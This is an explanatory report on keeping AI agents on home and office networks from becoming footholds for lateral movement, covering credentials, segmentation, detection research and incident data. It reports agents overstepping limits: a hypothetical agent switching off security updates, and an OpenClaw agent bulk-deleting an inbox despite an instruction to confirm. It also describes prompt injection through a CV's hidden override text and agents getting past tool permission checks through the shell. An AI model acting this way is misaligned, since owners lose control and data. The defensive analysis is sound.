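# Isolating AI agents on home and office networks: what the evidence on lateral movement shows

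## AI agents, networks and how one compromised machine endangers others

A tool-using agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an email account, with little human input between steps. Its owner sets a task in ordinary language. The model writes out an action, such as opening a folder or sending a message, ordinary software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next action. This loop can repeat many times before anyone checks it. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have deleted a file or sent a message. For this reason, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of research on confining agents, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, judge safety by what the whole system does as well as by what the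 model writes.

Some AI agents run on their supplier's computers, while others run on a machine that the owner provides, alongside the owner's own files and devices. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is a well-known example of the second kind. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat accounts. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, attributes OpenClaw's popularity to similar access and warns that the agent's built-in security controls are limited.

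### What the agent's machine holds

An agent that sorts invoices has to read the invoice folder. Unless someone has restricted its access, it can also read everything else its user account can read, which on a family computer may include years of photographs and tax papers.

An agent can usually also use any account its owner is logged in to. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a session cookie, a short string of characters, in the browser. While the cookie is valid, the site treats anyone who presents it as that person. Keys and tokens similarly let one program use another without anyone typing a password. Cookies, keys and tokens are all credentials, which prove identity to a system, and they often work equally well for the owner, the agent or a thief. Agents also tend to collect credentials in one place. OpenClaw's configuration file contains every credential the agent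 uses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned on Twitter/X that outsiders can read the whole file if an owner leaves a misconfigured web interface open to the internet, Krebs on Security reported.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes the result as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". Persistence matters because the agent keeps notes, settings and scheduled tasks between runs, so a harmful change to any of them remains in effect after the session that caused it.

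### The network around it

The agent's computer is also connected to the other devices on its local network, which joins the devices in one home or workplace by cable or Wi-Fi. *Home Network Security*, a guide from the US cyber defence agency CISA, lists routers, computers, smartphones, baby monitors and cameras as examples of such devices. The router connects them to the internet and normally contains a firewall, a filter that blocks connections according to rules. In a typical home, the firewall blocks uninvited connections from outside and allows nearly all connections from inside to the internet. Traffic from the agent's computer to another device in the same home usually doesn't pass through the firewall.

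A server is any computer that answers requests from other computers. In an office, a file server provides documents and a login server checks staff passwords. Home storage boxes and printers are also servers, although few owners would call them that.

On a flat network, any device can open a connection to any other. Organisations have often built something close to this without meaning to. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, observed that firms had become fairly good at guarding the edge of their networks, but that many of those networks still resembled open-plan offices inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, that nothing hinders attackers from moving on once they are past the edge.

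The first machine or account that an intruder controls inside a network is called the foothold, and going from there to other machines or accounts in the same environment is called lateral movement. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, what intruders want is seldom on the first machine, so they explore the network and then pivot, using each system they control as a relay to ones they could not reach directly. Often they need no special software, because a legitimate credential and the tools already on the computer are enough.

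In 2013, criminals obtained the login of a heating and ventilation contractor that worked for several shops of an American retail chain. The chain had given the contractor access to its network to monitor energy use and temperatures. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) recounts how the criminals used that login to reach the payment tills and copy customers' card details. The chain had not separated the contractor's access from the tills, which the contractor had no need to reach. According to the NSA, doing so could have prevented the theft.

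The blast radius of a machine or account is the set of systems and data that an intruder can reach after taking it over. For the contractor's login, this should have been only some thermostats and energy readings, but it also included the tills.

### Two example networks

Two invented networks make these terms concrete.

The home has 12 devices behind one router, including the agent's computer, a storage box with the family's files, a laptop owned by a parent's employer, a printer, a camera, a television, phones, a tablet and a games console. The agent reads the family's email and saves bills and school letters to the storage box, using a logged-in email session and the storage box's password.

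The office has 20 PCs, a file server, a login server, cloud accounts for email and bookkeeping, and one small computer that runs an agent. The agent collects suppliers' invoices from a shared mailbox, saves them on the file server and enters them in the books. It therefore has a login for the file server and tokens for the cloud accounts.

Suppose the home network is flat and somebody takes over the agent's computer. That computer can open a connection to all 11 other devices, but a connection doesn't guarantee access. The work laptop may refuse every request, while the storage box will accept because the agent has its password. The blast radius also includes the email account, which is hosted outside the home, because the agent has a live session for it. Other services send their password-reset messages to that account. The blast radius therefore depends on both the open network paths and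 the available credentials, and a plan that deals with one can leave the other untouched.

The small computer in the office may give an attacker a short route to the login server, even though it looks like the least important item on the inventory. This can happen if its login also works on some of the PCs, or if someone once used an administrator's password on it and the machine kept a copy. Whoever controls the login server can act as anyone on the staff.

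### How the agent's machine can turn hostile

The usual worry with an ordinary PC is that an outsider will break in or the user will open something harmful. A machine running an AI agent has both risks, and the agent adds others.

In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides text in their CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does.

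David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives instructions and documents together as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever rule it out entirely. "Confused deputy" is an older term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority, and on this account a language model is one by nature. The practical advice is therefore to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to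 plan for it.

In the worst case, a stranger's email could cause the home agent to leak the family's private data. According to a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, reported by Krebs on Security, an agent can leak data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The home agent needs the first two to read email and handle bills, so the third is the easiest to restrict. Limiting which outside addresses a machine may contact is called egress control.

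Malicious add-ons can also compromise the agent's machine. Add-ons give agents new abilities, and OpenClaw's users call them skills and download them from a public registry. Microsoft warns that installing a skill amounts to installing privileged code, and some add-ons found in public registries were barely disguised malware. In permissive set-ups, the agent can install a skill without asking anyone. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies also warn of tools published under names similar to those of legitimate ones, which a user or an agent could choose by mistake.

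Finally, an agent can exceed its task without an outsider's involvement. The same agencies describe a hypothetical agent told to keep a system running without interruption. It switches off security updates, which serves its goal because updates require restarts. Ambiguous instructions can have similar results, and an agent may also fail to follow clear ones. An OpenClaw agent deleted messages in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting.

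Real cases do not always fit one of these descriptions. In one attack on a coding agent, malware started on the machine. Willison (2026) first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that the model had never followed an instruction from the hostile website.

The other devices on the network face much the same risk whether an intruder controls the agent or the agent oversteps its task on its own. In both cases, the agent's machine sends requests that the owner does not want, using credentials that the owner supplied. Without an intruder there is strictly no foothold, but it still makes sense to treat the machine as a possible one. Microsoft similarly recommends assuming that an agent that can browse the web and install extensions will eventually process something malicious.

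An intruder who already has a foothold elsewhere on the office network might also plant text where the agent will read it, and so use the agent's access. Researchers at Orca Security, quoted by Krebs on Security, expect agents to make lateral movement simpler in this way.

### Three barriers and the question each answers

A virtual machine (VM) limits what the agent's code can access. It is a computer made of software, with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the physical machine, or host, on which it runs. A container is lighter: it isolates a group of processes, but they share the core of the host's operating system.

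A virtual local area network (VLAN) can limit what a machine can reach. It divides devices on the same cabling or Wi-Fi into groups, and traffic between groups must pass through a router or firewall, where a rule can block it. Dividing a network this way is called segmentation, and CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) describes its purpose as reducing the "blast area" of a compromised resource.

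Zero trust requires a check of identity and permission for every request, even one from a device on the local network. Any request that hasn't been approved is refused by default, instead of being allowed unless a rule forbids it.

A good answer to one of these questions may not help with another. An agent inside a VM may still be able to connect to the printer. A VLAN around the office agent's computer has no effect on the bookkeeping token, which works from anywhere on the internet.

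Most of what defenders know about such barriers comes from intrusions by people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems that belong under existing security practice, but they caution that governance designed for human actors does not always suit agents. Lessons about network paths and passwords seem most likely to carry over to agents, because an open connection carries traffic from any sender, and a file server that accepts a stolen password will accept it from a program as readily as from a person. Lessons about behaviour are more doubtful. A human intruder usually has to hunt for credentials, whereas an agent starts with those its owner gave it. Criminals also choose their victims and mostly want money, so the records of their intrusions reflect that motive, and an agent that has misread its instructions could go somewhere else.

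## How an intrusion spreads: open paths and reused credentials

An intruder who controls one machine usually finds out which other machines respond, collects the credentials stored on the first machine, and tries them on the others. When a login succeeds, the intruder repeats these steps from the new machine, which may connect to different machines and hold different credentials. The time from first access to the first such login is called the breakout time.

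Intruders rarely collect credentials by guessing passwords. In Kerberos, a login system that many offices use, a person logs in once with a password or smartcard. Their PC then receives and stores a digital ticket, which it presents for them so they don't have to log in again for every printer and folder. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) points out that anyone who controls the PC can use the ticket too. Kerberos is working as designed when this happens. A smartcard or other second factor protects the password but not the ticket, because the PC receives the ticket after the person has passed the check.

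### The network as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them, called edges. Here the nodes are machines and accounts. An edge runs from machine A to machine B under this condition:

An intruder can move from machine A to machine B when B accepts connections from A and either A holds a working credential for B or B has a flaw that the intruder can use.

On the graph, the blast radius is every node that an intruder can reach from the foothold by following edges. Accounts are nodes too. An edge runs from a machine to each account whose credentials it holds, and from an account to each system it opens. Cloud accounts normally accept connections from anywhere, so an intruder needs only the credential to reach them.

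Closing the network path from machine A to machine B stops an intruder from moving directly between them, whatever credentials A holds, whereas removing the credentials for B works only if B has no flaw the intruder can exploit. The intruder's gain also depends on the type of access. An ordinary staff login to a file server opens some documents, but an administrator's login gives control of the server and any credentials stored on it, so the intruder can spread further from there.

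The graph also shows why disconnecting one machine may not stop an intrusion. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes lateral movement as a routing problem, in which isolating a machine may cut the intruder off or only send them along another route. A password the intruder has already copied will work from any other machine they control until somebody changes it.

### Counting the edges in the office

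Suppose the foothold is one of the office's 20 PCs, and none of the PCs has a usable flaw. Each PC has a local administrator account, which exists only on that PC and fully controls it. All 20 accounts have the same password, a setup shortcut that Microsoft describes as common. On a flat network, the other 19 PCs accept both the connection and the password, so each is one step away. The same is true from every other PC, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 edges between PCs.

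If each PC instead has its own administrator password, the foothold's password works only on the foothold, and the number of PCs one step away falls from 19 to zero. Windows includes a tool, Microsoft's LAPS, that manages these passwords and changes them regularly. But the network paths are still open, so if five of the PCs have an unpatched flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, those five are one step away again.

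The next step is to block traffic between PCs by setting each PC's own firewall to refuse incoming connections unless a rule allows them. Other PCs can then no longer connect directly to the five unpatched ones. In Microsoft's experience, organisations often overlook this measure, although most office programs start their connections from the PC and don't need the server to open one back. CISA's *Monitor or Block Server Message Block (SMB) Protocol CM0062*, which covers the usual Windows file-sharing traffic, lists loss of access to shared files and devices among the risks. Microsoft suggests allowing that traffic only to the minimum set of servers.

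One leftover login can undo much of this. Suppose an administrator signed in to the foothold PC to fix a printer and never signed out, and that the administrator's account controls all 20 PCs and both servers. If the office has changed the passwords but not blocked the traffic, the other 19 PCs are one step away again. If it has done both, the intruder can't connect to the other PCs directly, but can still sign in to the login server as the administrator, because every PC has to be able to reach that server. If the PCs' firewalls accept connections from the login server so that staff can maintain the PCs from it, all 19 are two steps away.

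| Office set-up, with no usable flaws | PCs that accept a connection from the foothold | PCs one step away | PCs in the blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network, one shared password | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Flat network, separate passwords | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate passwords, PC-to-PC traffic blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat network, separate passwords, leftover administrator login | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Separate passwords, traffic blocked, leftover administrator login | 0 | 0 | 19 |

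Microsoft recommends keeping powerful accounts off ordinary machines. An administrator of the login server would use a separate computer for that work and another for email, and would change the password if it ended up on a less protected machine.

The agent's small computer is another node. If it has the same administrator password as the 20 PCs, an intruder can get from it to any of them in one step. Even after the office has fixed the problems with passwords, traffic and the leftover login, the agent's computer can still reach the file server and the cloud accounts, because the agent needs them to do its job.

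### The identity snowball in a large organisation

In an office of 20 PCs, someone could probably find the leftover login by asking around. Dunagan and colleagues studied a single organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, where nobody could have known every permission. They call an attack an "identity snowball" when the attacker takes over a machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over more machines, and repeats the process.

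Their graph also has nodes for security groups, lists of accounts that share permissions. An edge means that one node can control another, for example because an account is an administrator on a machine. Records from eight and a half days in March 2007 produced about 4.5 million edges. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to, and followed the edges from each. From 981 of them, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 other machines.

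That figure assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker who waits long enough eventually encounters all of these users. The researchers also tried the assumption most favourable to the defender, in which every ticket disappears immediately after login and no login recurs. Even then, an attacker starting from the median machine could reach more than 700 others within a day.

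Heat-ray, the program they built, looks for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, which is known as the sparsest cut problem. People need some of these edges, for example to maintain the servers, so the program shows its proposals to an administrator, learns from the answers which kinds of edge are disruptive to remove, and tries again. The number of starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which the researchers judged 1,745 workable.

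The first rounds revealed groups of thousands of accounts with administrator rights on a machine, and maintenance scripts that logged in to many machines under one powerful account. From the third round on, most changes dealt with unnecessary logins by powerful accounts, the same problem as in the office printer repair.

Simple rules did much worse, because a few remaining routes are enough to keep a large graph connected. Limiting accounts to one machine each, starting with the most powerful, still left about 776 dangerous starting points in 1,000. Removing administrator rights from the broadest groups left about 503, and combining the two rules left about 240.

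These results come from an analysis of permissions, and nobody attacked the organisation to check them. The researchers also assessed the proposals themselves, using guidelines drawn from their work with the organisation's administrators. The graph leaves out firewalls and treats every machine as open to connections from every other. The figure of 981 in 1,000 therefore describes what credentials alone would allow on a flat network, and blocking some of those connections would lower it.

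### Why most movement looks like an ordinary login

The intruder in the office reached the second PC by logging in to a service with the correct password, without exploiting a flaw in its code. Larroche (2026) notes in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* that many methods of lateral movement use the same software and protocols as administrators doing remote maintenance. A rule that flags lateral movement will therefore often flag remote maintenance too.

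This limits several familiar protections. Software updates prevent moves between machines that rely on a software flaw, but not those that rely on a credential. A malware scanner is unlikely to flag a remote-login program that came with the operating system. A hypervisor will not block a virtual machine's login to the file server, because the login uses the network connection as intended. Stopping that login requires closing the network path, revoking the credential or recognising that the login is illegitimate.

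In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) attempted the last of these at the cloud storage company Dropbox, using 15 months of data on more than 780 million logins between 2,327 internal machines. Looking for unusual logins was not enough because staff often make them, for example when they cover for a colleague or return from a long holiday. Even after the researchers removed routine traffic, flagging every new combination of user and machines would have produced more than 1,600 alarms a month.

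Hopper, a detection system, looks for chains of logins in which a person switches to credentials that aren't their own and reaches a machine they couldn't otherwise use. For example, if someone logs in from Alice's laptop to a server as Alice, then from that server as Bob to a machine Alice has never used, the chain is suspicious even though either login alone could be innocent.

Ordinary logs don't record whether the same person made two logins, so Hopper has to infer it. It links two logins if the second starts from the machine the first one reached, within 24 hours. If the user clearly switched credentials between them, Hopper raises an alarm when the chain reaches a machine that the first user hasn't logged in to in the past month. The switch is unclear if the second account's owner had also logged in to the machine in the middle that day, because the second login might really be theirs.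 In that case, Hopper scores how rare the chain is and reports only the most suspicious chains, up to a daily limit that the security team sets.

Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its logs, so the researchers tested Hopper on one exercise by the company's red team (employees who imitate attackers) and on 326 simulated attacks that they inserted into the logs. Hopper found 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alarms to find the same number. Hopper missed nine attacks because of errors in the company's records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. The other nine it missed followed routes that staff regularly used, and Hopper would have caught them with a daily allowance of 11 alarms instead of five.

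These are good results, but they come from a company that deliberately keeps each employee's access narrow. Where many people have powerful accounts, an intruder may never need a second credential, so there would be no switch between credentials to detect. Ho and colleagues say that such organisations would gain more from fixing their permissions than from any detection system. The system also produces nine false alarms a day, and a family has no one whose job is to read them. A 20-PC office probably doesn't either.

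Detectors may also do worse in use than in published tests. Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, retested three widely cited detectors, though not Hopper. One of the two test sets came from a real network, where 702 of roughly 370 million logins were malicious. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless logins there would produce about 37,000 false alarms and at most 702 correct ones. Earlier tests had left out many harmless logins, which greatly reduced this problem. Average precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged over different settings. For the best detector, it fell from 32% to 0.09% when Larroche put the omitted logins back.

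Hopper also discards more than 99% of logins before it starts, but its filters are mostly general rules that a defender could apply without knowing who the attacker is. This makes its score more believable than those that Larroche overturned. Removing edges will still protect a small network better than trying to detect their use.

### The credentials on an agent's machine

Because an agent's owner supplies its credentials deliberately, the collecting step may be complete on the day of installation, before anything has gone wrong.

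This also weakens detection methods like Hopper's. The office agent logs in to the file server every day with its own account. If an outsider takes control of the agent and uses that account to copy every document the agent opens, the log records the usual account connecting from the usual machine. Hopper would classify the chain of logins as harmless because nobody switched credentials.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that coding agents generally inherit whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment. An owner taking stock should look in these places:

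- Browser sessions, often including email and bookkeeping.
- SSH keys, which are files that let one computer log in to another, usually a server, without a typed password.
- Cloud tokens, which command-line programs save after a login and which may carry permission to create or delete whole machines.
- Plain-text settings files and environment variables, the values that an operating system hands to a program when it starts. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks tell developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.
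- The mailbox, which receives one-time login codes as well as letters. An agent that reads the family's email can read those codes too.

Settings files are a particular concern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that make these connections. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a system for granting limited permissions that the owner can withdraw. According to GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, the instructions for MCP servers often recommend putting credentials directly in the settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in such files on public GitHub pages in 2025. Ganesan reports that only 2,117 of these were valid, but the keys in a working agent's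 settings file must be valid for the agent to do its job.

Restrictions inside the agent don't reliably protect stored credentials. Li, Huang and colleagues examined three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026). By default, the agents execute the model's output with the full permissions of the user's account. Access checks apply only to individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command shell. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that scripts in an agent's skills, a type of add-on, also inherit access to the machine's credential stores.

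Some evidence of how many credentials a machine can hold comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' tokens and uses them to insert itself into the software packages those developers maintain. An intruder in an office follows the same cycle, with PCs instead of packages. On 6,943 machines infected by the worm's second version, GitGuardian counted 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct credentials. Each credential existed in about nine places on average, so deleting one copy would often have left others behind. These figures are weaker evidence about personal computers, since 59% of the machines were automated systems for building software (The Hacker News, 2026).

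An attacker can use an agent to collect credentials. In a 2025 attack on Nx, a package of developer tools, malware used AI command-line programs already installed on victims' machines to search for secrets. Ganesan reports that the attack gathered 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines.

Ganesan proposes keeping a separate key for each service in secure hardware, where neither the model nor malware running under the same user account could copy it. Nobody has yet built the full design, and it is not meant to stop an outsider from misleading the agent into misusing a service the owner has allowed it to use. For the office agent, a token that can only enter invoices would expose far less than one that can also approve payments.

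## What intrusion records from organisations show

Companies that investigate intrusions publish yearly figures on how intruders got in, which logins they used and how quickly they moved. Six of these reports from 2026 cover roughly the same period, late 2024 to the end of 2025. Their headline percentages often seem to contradict each other, mostly because the publishers count different things.

### Who collected the records

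Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. About 31% came from teams that customers call after an incident, and the rest from customers whose networks Sophos already monitors. The report is the closest match to the example office, since 56% of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer. Sophos excluded cases whose details it could not clarify. It published the underlying data on GitHub, with more data removed to protect customers, so outsiders can check the calculations.

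Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* draws on more than 750 cases that its investigation team, Unit 42, handled between October 2024 and September 2025. Clients ranged in size from fewer than 50 staff to more than 100,000. The company acknowledges that the cases lean towards larger clients with more mature security, and it deliberately emphasised cases that reveal new trends.

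Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes investigations from 2025. Mandiant, part of Google, reports more than 500,000 hours of work but doesn't give a number of cases. However, the percentages in its breakdown by industry match whole numbers of cases if the total is 412, which would make one percentage point about four organisations.

The largest collection of these records is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) (2026). Its cases come from Verizon's own investigators and from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), this edition includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which someone gained unauthorised access to confidential data.

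The remaining two publishers are best known for the breakout times they report. CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average breakout time for "eCrime", its term for financially motivated intrusions. In *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, Feminella and Keyes (2026) draw on thousands of incidents that their employer, ReliaQuest, investigated during 2025.

| Publisher | Sample | Credentials | Speed | Spread |
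|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 cases | Identity-related root cause in 67% | Median of 3.4 hours to the first attempt on the login system | Remote desktop used inside the network in 66% |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 cases | Identity weakness played a material role in nearly 90% | Data theft within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter; median two days | Two or more "attack surfaces" in 87% |
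| Mandiant | About 412 investigations | Stolen credentials were the way in for 9% | Median of 14 days before detection | Remote login services in 30.6% |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches | Credential abuse was the way in for 13%, and appeared at some stage in 39% | – | – |
| CrowdStrike | Financially motivated intrusions in 2025 | – | Average breakout 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | – |
| Feminella and Keyes | Thousands of incidents | Powerful access from the start in 47% | Average breakout 34 minutes; fastest 4 minutes | – |

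### How often credentials were involved

The figures in the credentials column range from 9% to nearly 90%. Mandiant's 9% covers only cases in which the intruder got in with stolen credentials. The company lists voice phishing (11%) and email phishing (6%) separately, although both are often used to steal logins. Sophos puts password guessing, phishing, stolen tokens and abused business relationships into one identity category. It also records why the first access worked rather than how the intruder got in. In 42% of Sophos's cases, investigators knew a credential had been compromised but could not establish how, often because logs were missing.

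Palo Alto Networks' figure is the most loosely defined. The company first describes the cases as ones in which identity weaknesses "played a material role", but later as ones in which identity was either a main route of attack or a critical source for the investigation. The second description could include cases where login records only helped the investigators. The company also says identity weaknesses were a determining factor in over half of the intrusions, and this lower figure is more useful for deciding what to fix.

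In the DBIR, software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. They account for 31% of breaches, while credential abuse has fallen to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Updates alone are probably not enough to protect an office, because SpyCloud reports that credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches. If the 13% and 39% figures cover the same breaches, intruders in about a quarter of them got in some other way and abused credentials afterwards.

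Once inside, intruders often try to gain more powerful rights than they started with, which is called privilege escalation. The DBIR also found that in 83% of the incidents where this happened, they exploited no software flaw, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). CIS, which publishes guides to secure settings, attributes these cases largely to bad settings, excessive permissions and misused credentials. So although installing every software update would keep out many intruders, it would do much less against one already inside.

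### Why breakout times differ

CrowdStrike's average breakout time is 29 minutes and ReliaQuest's is 34. Both companies define the term the same way, judging by IBTimes UK's account of CrowdStrike's definition in *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* (2026). The five-minute difference probably means little, because CrowdStrike's average leaves out spies, who can wait, and the two companies watch different customers with different tools. A tool that records the first malicious download starts timing earlier than one that records only the first suspicious login.

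One company's figures from different years are easier to compare. CrowdStrike's average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). The mix of customers and tools has presumably changed as well, but that alone can't easily explain a fall from 98 minutes to 29. Feminella and Keyes attribute much of the speed at ReliaQuest's customers to intruders who arrive with a powerful account and so don't spend time obtaining one.

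Very different sets of breakout times can have the same average. Nine breakouts of 10 minutes and one of 200 minutes average 29 minutes, and so do ten breakouts of 29 minutes each. An owner who responded in 20 minutes would be too late for nine of the ten breakouts in the first case but in time for all ten in the second. The records of 27 seconds and four minutes each come from a single intrusion, so they show what is possible, probably with automation, rather than what is usual. A company that watches more intrusions will also tend to see a faster record.

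The averages also leave out every intrusion that never spread beyond its first machine, because it has no breakout time. If 60 of 100 intrusions never spread and the other 40 spread after an average of 29 minutes, the published figure would still be 29 minutes.

Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is the median time between one criminal group gaining access to a network and a second group receiving access from the first, not a breakout time. Mandiant found such hand-offs in 9% of its incidents. They are often this fast because the first group installs the second group's malware for it. The second group may then do nothing for a while. In one case, about 70 minutes passed before the hand-off and another 45 before the second group began exploring the network.

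Sophos found that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to make their first attempt on Active Directory, the Windows service that manages accounts and logins in many offices. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, but the median was two days.

Even 3.4 hours is too short for a small office that relies on someone noticing an intrusion. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, started running outside business hours. Evenings, nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week, so criminals do prefer them, but less strongly than the 88% suggests. Any barrier therefore has to be in place beforehand and work without anyone watching.

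### How many intrusions spread

Sophos, Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant give no headline count of intrusions that stayed on one machine. Their closest figures show how often intruders used particular methods of lateral movement. Sophos found intruders using remote desktop, a Windows service for controlling another computer, inside the network in 66% of cases. Mandiant found a wider category of remote login services, which also includes Windows file sharing and SSH, in 30.6% of 412 investigations. No other lateral movement method on its list appeared in more than 6.3%.

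Roughly a third to two-thirds of these intrusions therefore involved an ordinary remote login to another machine. In some of the others, intruders spread by other methods or moved between cloud accounts, and some will have moved without leaving a record investigators could find. The two companies' customers differ, so the gap between 31% and 66% doesn't show that small organisations are more exposed.

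The "attack surfaces" in Palo Alto Networks' 87% figure are categories such as people, identities, endpoints (PCs and other devices) and email, so the figure doesn't measure how far intrusions spread. If a criminal tricks one employee into running malware that steals a password, the intrusion has touched people, endpoints and identities without leaving the employee's laptop.

Some intrusions stopped early, or at least paused. In 2025, several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform. In the incidents that Mandiant investigated, the intruders went no further than setting up a foothold and looking around.

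Mandiant also describes two intrusions at a single organisation that began in almost the same way. In the first, an employee downloaded a tampered copy of a popular SSH program. A second criminal group took over that access, moved to other machines, stole customer data and deployed ransomware across the network. During the clean-up, someone downloaded another tampered program, and a different group started moving through the network. This time the security team was on alert and removed the intruders within two hours. Mandiant notes that detecting the download earlier could have limited the damage to one system.

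### What government testers found

CISA also tests organisations that ask for it, so its findings aren't limited to attacks in which criminals succeeded. In one such test, which CISA described in November 2024, its red team broke into an American critical-infrastructure organisation through a remote-control page that an earlier security test had left on a web server. From there the team reached the internal network, took control of the Windows domain (the system of shared logins for the organisation's PCs and servers) and gained access to several sensitive business systems.

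The organisation had a boundary between its internet-facing servers and its internal network, but the rules left a path through it. Blocking connections from those servers to the internal network would have closed that path. Shared storage also held private keys and a plain-text password that worked elsewhere, and removing them would have made the next steps harder. Staff noticed some of the early activity but did not act on it promptly.

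In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard published the results of a search for intruders at another critical-infrastructure organisation. They found none, although the organisation kept too few logs for the search to be conclusive. They did find that many workstations shared local administrator accounts with the same passwords, which is the shortcut described in the previous section's office example. Scripts on the network contained those passwords in plain text, and the accounts could log in remotely.

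The organisation had put its industrial control equipment on a separate VLAN, but ordinary user accounts on the office side could still reach it. A network diagram would have shown the equipment as segmented, so an owner needs to test the rules between VLANs by trying to connect from one to the other.

In an earlier CISA exercise, reported in February 2023, the red team moved between several sites of a large organisation without the defenders detecting it, but a prompt for a second login factor kept it out of one of the sensitive systems it was after. Commercial reports rarely describe this kind of partial defensive success, because customers mostly call investigators about barriers that failed.

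These are three organisations out of many thousands, so they can't show how common each weakness is. CISA also chooses which exercises to publish, and one with many lessons makes a more useful advisory than an uneventful one. Still, the testers had no product to sell, and they found the same stored credentials and excessive permissions that the companies describe.

### NotPetya at Maersk

The best-known case of spread through a poorly divided network is NotPetya, malware that entered companies in June 2017 through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread by itself, using a Windows flaw and credentials it collected on each machine. At the shipping company Maersk, it spread from Ukraine to offices and ports around the world. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The journalist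 Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that year that some of Maersk's IT managers had warned about poor segmentation before the attack. He also reported that the company rebuilt its login system from a single surviving copy in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware arrived.

### The networks missing from the records

All six publishers sell security products or services, which influences the numbers they put in the headline but doesn't make their counts false. Feminella and Keyes open with a four-minute breakout, then recommend a ReliaQuest product with an average containment time of four minutes. SpyCloud, which sells monitoring of stolen credentials, stresses that 73% of ransomware victims in the DBIR had a credential leak or an infection with password-stealing malware in the previous year. It gives no matching figure for organisations that avoided ransomware,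 so readers can't tell whether 73% is unusual.

The publishers also disagree about AI, which is another reason for caution. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries using AI. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload, a fake video that the intended victim reported in time. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Attackers can use AI on their own computers, where investigators won't see it, so a low count is weak evidence that they rarely use it.

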